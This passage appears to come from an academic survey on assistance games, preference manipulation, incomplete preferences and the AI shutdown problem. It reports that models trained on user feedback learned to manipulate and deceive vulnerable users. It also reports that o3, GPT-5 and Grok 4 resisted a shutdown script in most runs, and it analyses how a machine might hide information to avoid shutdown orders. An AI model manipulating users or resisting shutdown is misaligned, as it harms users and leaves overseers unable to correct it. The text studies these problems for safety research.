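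The machine's questions may also help form a person's values. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) starts from research suggesting that people form preferences in new situations by reflecting, and uses conversations with a language model to help them reflect. These conversations may give the machine better answers, but they break one of Skyrms's conditions for the value-of-information theorem, that an observation must not change the thing observed.

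### Making people easier to please

The machine in the hotel example had no effect on the drift, but a real assistant affects what people want. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that when someone keeps making the same choice, it may partly reflect what a system showed them earlier.

Suppose the machine can raise U by 20 by praising luxury hotels for a few weeks. Its uncertainty has settled at a standard deviation of 21, and it will ask before it books.

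| | Without the praise | With the praise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of U | 10 | 30 |
| Probability that the person agrees to the booking | 68% | 92% |
| Expected value of asking | 14.4 | 30.8 |
| Δ | 4.4 | 0.8 |

The machine gains 16.4 by changing the person's taste. It respects the person's veto throughout, but the veto gives little protection because the machine has already persuaded the person by the time they have to answer. The original assistance game couldn't have this problem, since nothing the machine did could change θ.

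Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study this incentive in general. Two of them, Stuart Russell and Anca Dragan, also co-wrote the 2016 definition of assistance games. In one of their examples, a machine can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. Under his original preferences, Bob rates the first exposure at −100. Once he has changed, he rates each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, a machine that adds up his ratings as he gives them will get a higher total by showing him the theories for at least three rounds.

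Carroll and colleagues study a class of simple cases with two reward functions, where a change from one to the other is permanent. They prove that if the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, a machine that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change. Making the machine short-sighted removes some incentives to influence people but strengthens others. For instance, it strengthens the incentive to use clickbait, which attracts readers immediately and only later loses their trust.

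They then compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences the machine should serve.

| The preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The machine gains by creating preferences that are easy to satisfy |
| The person's at the end | Earlier objections to being changed don't count |
| The person's at the start | Later changes of mind don't count |
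| Those the person would have had without the machine | The machine can't help the person improve on them, and may still change the person |
| The person's at each moment, provided that they develop as they would have without the machine | The machine may be unable to do anything |
| The person's now, ignoring the future | Clickbait still pays |
| One set that the designers consider correct | Somebody has to choose it |
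| All those the person could come to have, each of which must rate the result at least as highly as inaction | The machine may be unable to do anything |

A machine that serves a person's original preferences can still have a motive to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A machine that serves his original ambition would turn him into an unhappy poet and keep him writing.

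In this comparison, Carroll and colleagues assume that everyone's possible preferences, and the ways they change, are already known. Knowing all the facts about a person therefore still leaves open which of their preferences should count. Observing Bob further would not settle that question, so it is a case of fundamental moral uncertainty, and whoever designs the machine has to answer it.

Later studies suggest that the incentive is real. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get good feedback from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive them. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving well with everyone else.

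Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, from one week in December 2025. Between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations included a severe case of someone handing their moral judgments over to the assistant. They found no case in which someone's value judgments had actually become distorted, although transcripts seldom reveal what a person's own values are. In a separate set of conversations, users rated those with a moderate or severe potential to distort people's beliefs, values or actions more favorably than average.

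A machine therefore can't take either approval or a lack of complaints as a sign that its influence was acceptable. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) reports that an AI adviser's personalised replies changed what people did without detectably changing how they rated the adviser.

### Which changes are legitimate

A machine that people talk to every day can't avoid influencing them, and often they want it to, as when they ask it to teach them something. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose limits on influence in place of a ban. The machine shouldn't set a person's immediate wants against their deeper commitments. The person should still endorse what happened when they look back on it. The machine shouldn't make their factual beliefs less accurate, and when it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open. There should also be a limit on how far and how fast the machine changes them.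 If θₜ stands for the person's preferences at time t, the limit on the total change is

Σ d(E[θₜ | the machine's policy], E[θₜ | a baseline policy]) ≤ B,

where d measures the distance between the two expected states and B is the amount of influence allowed.

With a limit of 5, this rule would forbid the praise for luxury hotels, which moves the person's expected taste by 20. It correctly allows random drift, which leaves the expected taste unchanged. But it would also allow a machine to make half its users fanatical about something and the other half fanatically opposed to it, because the average wouldn't move. The result also depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for a teaching system, and they accept that a baseline of doing nothing would protect addictions and other harmful preferences.

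Approving of a change in one's values afterward isn't enough to justify the change, since Bob the conspiracy theorist is glad that the machine converted him. Gloor imagines a sweet so delicious that people who taste it would give up all their other values for more. To them, the change might feel like being convinced by an argument.

A better test would cover the process as well as the result. A change is legitimate if it doesn't depend on false beliefs that the machine encouraged, and if the person would have agreed to the machine's methods beforehand, knowing how they worked, and still accepts them afterwards. The machine also shouldn't earn a higher score just because the person has become easier to satisfy. Alice's change of mind after hearing a trusted friend's advice passes. Bob's conversion fails because he would have refused it, and the hotel campaign fails because the machine chose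 its message to win approval.

This strict test would sometimes stop a machine from helping. For example, someone with an addiction may refuse treatment and later be grateful to those who insisted on it. The test also gives no clear answer when a person's consent changes. Carroll and colleagues describe someone who tells an assistant to refuse all future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. The assistant has to override one sincere instruction to follow the other.

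Under-defined values are harder still, because even an honest adviser can change the outcome. Suppose Alice would buy the bed nets in 80% of cases if she first heard the argument for helping strangers, but in only 40% if she first heard the argument for living her own life. The machine has to present the arguments in some order. She might agree to either order beforehand and be content with either result, so both orders would pass the test. The machine could tell her that the order matters and show her how she would respond to each. She would then know as much about her own reactions as the machine does, but she would still have to decide what to do with the £20.

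## Models that leave some values unranked

Even if a machine knew exactly how Alice would respond to every argument about the £20, her values might not determine what to do with it. If the machine uses a probability distribution over reward functions, it will rank the bed nets against dinner anyway. Designers can avoid this by giving the machine a set of reward functions with no weights.

### Sets without weights

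With a set of reward functions, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected reward under every function in the set. When the functions disagree, the machine leaves the options unranked, so its preferences are incomplete.

Suppose a person has two conflicting attitudes towards an action. The action is worth +10 by one attitude and −6 by the other, while switching the machine off is worth 0 by both. Neither attitude is the correct one, so the person's decision can't be evidence of which one is. If the machine defers, the person will approve the action half the time.

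| The machine's choice | First attitude | Second attitude | Average with equal weights | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −6 | 2 | −6 |
| Defer | 5 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A machine acts if it gives the two attitudes equal weight. It switches off if it follows a worst-case rule, choosing the option whose lowest score is highest. If it requires both attitudes to agree, it ranks none of the three options above another, so it may defer, but it may just as well act or switch off.

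Unranked options are not equally good. If acting and switching off were equally good, adding 1 to both of the action's scores would make acting better. But the action would then score 11 and −5, and the two options would still be unranked. In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr gives the example of someone torn between a Taiwanese restaurant and an Indian one. A $1 discount at the Taiwanese restaurant makes it a better option than before, but the person is still torn.

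This resistance to small improvements makes deference harder to encourage. If the two attitudes are weighted equally, the machine in the table will defer when its designers add a bonus above 1 for deferring. If both attitudes must agree, the bonus must exceed 5 before deferring outranks acting, because the first attitude scores acting 5 points higher.

Carr focuses on moral theories that don't give every option an exact score. Such a theory has "imprecise choiceworthiness", meaning that the strength of its reasons for an option is a range. The range does not express uncertainty about an unknown exact number. Carr compares it to the latitude of Chile, which runs from 17° to 56° south and can't be correctly given as a single figure.

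Philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing between such ranges, and not all of the rules permit deferring. The rule used so far permits an option unless another option beats it under every function. A stricter rule in Carr's survey permits only options that are best under at least one function. Acting is best by the first attitude and switching off by the second, but deferring is best by neither, so the stricter rule forbids it.

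### People who have to choose

Benavoli and colleagues argue that assistants need to represent incomplete preferences because people often have them. They model assistance as a signalling game, in which a player with private information sends a message to another, who then acts. The message is a record of the person's choices, which the machine uses to estimate their utility function before choosing among the three moves of the off-switch game. When the person has a single utility function, the results largely match those of the original game. They also find that if sending messages takes effort, a machine with no uncertainty never defers, even to a person who never errs.

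The results change when a person with conflicting attitudes has to pick one option every time. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the person weights the attitudes slightly differently each time. In the example, the person accepts the action whenever the weight on the first attitude is above 0.375. If that weight averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they accept about 89% of the time. They would always accept an action worth 2 by both attitudes, even though the two actions have the same average value.

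A machine that assumes a single utility function treats the refusals as errors. If it is sure that the action is worth 2, it calculates that deferring is worth about 1.8, so it acts without asking. But the person refused because they were torn and had no way to say so, not because they made a mistake.

Developers who train language models on human preferences usually create this problem by showing people two responses and requiring them to choose one. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say they can't choose. In their simulation, a machine recovered two separate utility functions from 100 choices in which the person could keep more than one option.

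Someone who says "I can't choose" may be torn between the options or may find them too similar to tell apart. Benavoli and colleagues model these as different conditions, and the restaurant example suggests a way to distinguish them. If one of two hotels becomes noticeably cheaper, someone who can't tell them apart will usually take it, while someone who is torn often won't.

### Whether there is a function to learn

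*The Specification Trap* objected that an assistance game can't represent doubt about whether a person has a utility function at all. Using sets of utility functions partly answers this objection, because a person with complete preferences is the special case in which the set contains only one function. A machine could therefore assign a probability of 70% to Alice having a single ranking and 30% to her having two that conflict. The probabilities would represent the machine's doubt about Alice, and the set would represent any conflict within her values.

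Combining uncertainty between moral theories with imprecision within them is harder than it looks. In an example of Carr's, someone thinks two moral theories are equally likely, and each is imprecise enough that two functions are needed to represent it. To average across the theories, the person has to pair each function from one with a function from the other.

| How the functions are paired | Possible averages for option A | Possible averages for option B | Result |
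|---|---|---|---|
| First with first, second with second | 4.5 or 0 | 1 or 2 | Unranked |
| First with second, second with first | 2.5 or 2 | 1.5 either way | A is better |

Nothing in either theory determines the right pairing. Using every possible pairing avoids an arbitrary choice but ignores real connections, such as when two theories have identical accounts of the value of self-realisation. Carr favours assigning probabilities to claims about how the options compare rather than to whole theories. The problem is milder for an assistant if each attitude is about the same thing in every hypothesis. For example, the assistant may know that Sartre's student cares about his mother and about the war, but not how much he cares about each.

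*The Specification Trap* raises a further objection, based on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's argument that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to discover. According to the paper, a machine with incomplete preferences only postpones the weighing. When it has to act, it must use a hidden weighting, choose arbitrarily, or ask a person, which isn't practical for every decision.

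The objection is right about the first two possibilities. The student's case showed this, since a tie-breaking rule would have decided whether he went to war. The third is less of a problem, because an assistant could choose hotels on its own and ask only about the few decisions on which the person's serious attitudes conflict.

The paper also applies Hume's point to the person's answers, since what somebody chose doesn't settle what anyone ought to choose. This is a problem if the machine treats the answer as evidence of a moral truth, but less of a problem if the person is deciding a question their attitudes left open and the machine is only carrying out that decision.

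### Whether incompleteness preserves deference

Benavoli and colleagues then study the signalling game with a separate score for each attitude, as in the multi-objective account of moral uncertainty. They assume that a torn person keeps things as they are, and report that under these assumptions deferring to a rational person is never worse than acting or doing nothing. They explain that the result concerns cases where one option is better on every score, and that otherwise the machine remains undecided and takes no action.

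Outside those cases, a machine can have a reason to override a rational person. For example, it might be able to submit a form for Sartre's student that leads either to a posting with the Free French or to an exemption from service. The student knows which outcome the form leads to, but the machine thinks the two are equally likely.

| | Score for fighting | Score for his mother |
|---|---|---|
| The form leads to a posting | 10 | −6 |
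| The form leads to an exemption | −6 | 10 |
| The machine's average for submitting it | 2 | 2 |
| The student decides | 0 | 0 |

The student is torn whichever form it is, so he leaves it unsubmitted and scores 0 on both counts. The machine estimates that submitting the form without asking would be better on both. This is partly defensible, since the student might have agreed to submit the form if he had known as little as the machine. But the machine would be overriding someone who knows more than it does and has made no error. This could not happen in the original off-switch game, because a rational person's veto prevented only losses.

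*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* argues, more hopefully, that several utility functions are harder to estimate than one, so the machine will probably be more uncertain and defer more often. But this extra deference comes from ordinary uncertainty about the person, and it would fade as the machine learned.

Designers may also want a machine to use a set of probabilities when it has too little information for an exact one. Neth warns that agents with imprecise probabilities may avoid even free information, so Good's theorem no longer guarantees that they will choose to hear the person's answer.

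Suppose an action is worth +10 if the person likes it and −6 if they don't, and the machine assigns equal probability to each. The person's answer would be right with probability q, which the machine can only place between 30% and 95%. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. Deferring to the answer has an expected value of 8q − 3, which ranges from −0.6 to 4.6. A machine that follows a worst-case rule compares −0.6 with 2 and acts at once.

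The machine is so cautious about the person's answer that it would rather not hear it. After a "yes", the probability that the person likes the action would be between 30% and 95%, and at 30% acting is worth −1.2. After a "no", the range would be 5% to 70%, and at 5% acting is worth −5.2. The machine would switch off in both cases. Because it can foresee this, it estimates that listening would reduce its payoff from 2 to 0. A machine that put the person's reliability at exactly 80% would instead expect a payoff of 3.4 from asking.

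Benavoli and colleagues reply to Neth that designers can separate the two uses of sets. A machine can use precise probabilities to learn that a person has incomplete preferences, as in their simulation. This removes the vague estimate of the person's reliability, but it doesn't solve the whole problem. The machine with the student's form already had precise probabilities. If it followed a worst-case rule, it would submit the form when it didn't know where the form led and refuse once it knew, so it would have a reason not to find out.

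Neth argues more generally that strong assumptions, such as precise probabilities and perfect access to what people want, allow interesting proofs that machines will defer but may not fit real machines. Weakening these assumptions makes the proofs apply to more machines, but then much less can be proved.

Caution can also prevent a machine from helping. Suppose two requests arrive one after the other. The first scores +10 by one attitude and −6 by the other, and the second scores −6 and +10. A machine that follows a worst-case rule and considers each request separately refuses both, although accepting both would have scored +4 by each attitude. One rule that Carr discusses prevents this by requiring all the choices in a sequence to be best under the same function. To apply this rule, the machine has to recognise that the two requests belong together.

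A worst-case rule does not always favour switching off either, because one of the student's attitudes may count doing nothing as a serious loss. The rule compares the worst score of each option, so if doing nothing scored −8 by that attitude, the machine would prefer an action whose worst score was −6.

### A machine with no preference about when it stops

Some researchers try to make machines defer to people without relying on the machines' uncertainty about rewards. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) sets three requirements for such a machine: it shuts down when someone presses a button, it doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and it otherwise pursues its goals competently.

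Thorstad describes a theorem of Thornley's that shows why this is difficult. A machine can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely, or make one more likely. The theorem assumes that the machine cares only about the outcome, not about whether it has interfered with the button. Given this and five other assumptions, the machine will prevent the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button unpressed, and cause the press if it prefers what it expects to get with the button pressed. Most goals are easier for a machine to achieve while it is running, so many machines would prevent the press.

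The theorem applies only to a machine that has such a preference. Thornley suggests using results like this to guide the search for a solution, and one proposal is to train machines without that preference. Such a machine would rank any two futures in which it shuts down at the same time, but would have no preference between futures in which it shuts down at different times, however much either future was improved.

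In Benavoli and colleagues' model, the person's preferences have gaps that the machine tries to represent, whereas here the machine's own preferences have a gap, which concerns only when it is shut down. Its ranking of everything else could be complete, and could even be badly wrong.

A machine that makes paperclips illustrates the proposal. Resisting shutdown takes effort that would otherwise produce one more paperclip, but it raises the machine's chance of running for longer from 20% to 80%.

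| | Paperclips if it shuts down early | Paperclips if it shuts down late | Chance of a late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 10 | 50 | 20% | 18 |
| Resist shutdown | 9 | 49 | 80% | 41 |

A machine that maximises the expected number of paperclips resists shutdown. The proposed machine compares allowing and resisting shutdown separately for each shutdown time. Allowing it gives 10 paperclips instead of 9 if the shutdown is early, and 50 instead of 49 if it is late, so the machine allows it. It does not give up any paperclips to change how long it will run.

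One worry is that a machine without a preference will pick at random, and so will sometimes resist. Supporters answer that a competent machine never faces a pure choice between a short future and a long one, because every action leaves some chance of each. The machine can therefore always compare actions as the table does, and resisting comes out worse as long as it uses up something the machine values.

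Other objections are harder to answer completely:

- The machine might block a shutdown by accident, for example by building over the button because the site was convenient. Several independent switches would make this unlikely.
- It might build other machines that resist. Exact copies would share its lack of preference, but different machines might not.
- Surviving an attempted shutdown might be evidence that it is powerful. It would then expect to make more paperclips if it resisted and survived than if it allowed shutdown and happened to survive, and the comparison in the table would no longer clearly favour allowing it.
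- It might still work against people who obstruct it without trying to shut it down. The reply is that people could then shut it down.

Thorstad argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem carry a high "safety tax", meaning they reduce the machine's performance. That could happen here. If a delivery robot learned to treat a flat battery as one more kind of shutdown, it might not spend a minute recharging. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely machines are to resist shutdown in dangerous situations.

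Thorstad also questions whether a machine must lack a preference in order to be stopped. A dog may drop something disgusting when its owner asks, even though it still wants to eat it. A machine could similarly be designed to prefer shutting down when someone asks it to, and only then.

### Strict priority for a shutdown order

Benavoli and colleagues develop a design of this kind. They show that when the value of obeying is added to the value of the task, the machine can meet Thornley's requirements only if the value of obeying depends on what the person has asked for. The machine must gain by shutting down when told to shut down, and by staying on when told to stay on.

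They also doubt that a machine could learn this reliably from examples. If the data don't record what the person had asked for, the machine may learn only that people usually want it on, or usually want it off. They suggest building the rule in and letting the machine learn only the value of the tasks.

A fixed bonus for obeying isn't enough. If the bonus is 100 and each unfinished task is worth 40, a machine with two tasks left will shut down, but a machine with three will carry on. Making the bonus infinite creates a different problem. Infinity plus 40 is no larger than infinity plus 10, so the machine can no longer rank a good task above a poor one.

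Benavoli and colleagues therefore recommend a lexicographic ordering, which works like the order of words in a dictionary. The machine first compares options by whether they comply with the shutdown instruction, and compares them by the value of the task only if they tie. No number of tasks can outweigh the instruction, but the machine can still distinguish between tasks when it is free to do them.

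Telling a model that an instruction has priority differs from building that priority into the model. Thorstad describes an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 language models were solving a list of maths problems when they learned that asking for the next problem would run a script to shut them down. Three of the models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply, resistance fell to 2% or less in o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. A team at DeepMind later removed the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions, but stating the priority in the prompt did not eliminate it in every model.

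Strict priority also has a drawback. As *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out, a lexicographic machine puts even a minute gain on its first objective ahead of any gain on its second. Suppose its first objective is to comply with orders to stop, and its second is to complete a task. If each check for a stop order makes compliance slightly more likely, the machine will keep checking and never start the task, even when there is almost certainly no such order. Designers could make it ignore very small differences, but many small differences can add up to a large one.

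Benavoli and colleagues recognise this problem for other rules. A machine that gave strict priority to not killing anyone could never drive to fetch coffee, because every journey carries some risk of a fatal accident. They think a shutdown instruction is easier to handle because its meaning is fairly clear and designers can prepare for what follows, just as a qualified pilot can take over when an autopilot switches off. This is a good answer when the machine controls one vehicle with a driver ready, but a weaker one when stopping halfway is dangerous and nobody can take over.

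A machine with this rule also obeys anyone who can give the order, so even the toddler on the way to preschool could stop the car. Designers would have to specify who has authority and make sure the machine can recognise them. A machine guided by uncertainty estimates how far to trust each person, which is more flexible, but its estimates can be wrong.

A more serious gap is that a machine that obeys shutdown orders may still try to avoid receiving them. Benavoli and colleagues assume that the value of the task doesn't depend on whether the machine is on, but a machine usually can't finish a task once it has shut down. It might then satisfy its first objective by being ready to obey, and serve its second, the task, by hiding whatever would lead people to give the order. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks several safety objectives above the ordinary task, and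 one of them requires the machine to leave the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. That would rule out disabling the switch, but it is harder to rule out every way of influencing the person's decision, because almost anything the machine does or reports might affect it.

The same paper proves that accepting correction and benefiting people are logically independent, so a machine can have either property without the other. For example, a machine that always stops when told to can do great harm before anyone tells it to stop.

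These designs also cover less than an assistance game was meant to. Consider what each would do about Alice's £20.

| Design | Would it let Alice stop it? | Would it ask before booking dinner? |
|---|---|---|
| Average over reward functions | If her decision is informative enough | If her decision is informative enough |
| Set of reward functions without weights | It may, but needn't, if the options are unranked | It may, but needn't, if the options are unranked |
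| No preference about when it stops | Yes, if resisting would use up anything it values | Only if its other goals favour asking |
| Strict priority for shutdown orders | Yes, once she gives the order | Only if its other goals favour asking |

Designers could combine the last design with a set of reward functions. The machine would use the set to identify decisions on which Alice's attitudes conflict, and a second high-priority rule would require it to ask her about those decisions. Because the reason to ask comes from the rule, it would not weaken as the machine learned more about Alice, and it would be strongest where the machine had learned that she was torn.

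The rule would need limits. Nearly every choice goes against some attitude of Alice's, so the machine should ask only when at least two of the conflicting attitudes are strong. It should also check each possible outcome separately, because the student's form was better on both counts on average, and a machine that checked only the averages would have found no conflict and submitted it.
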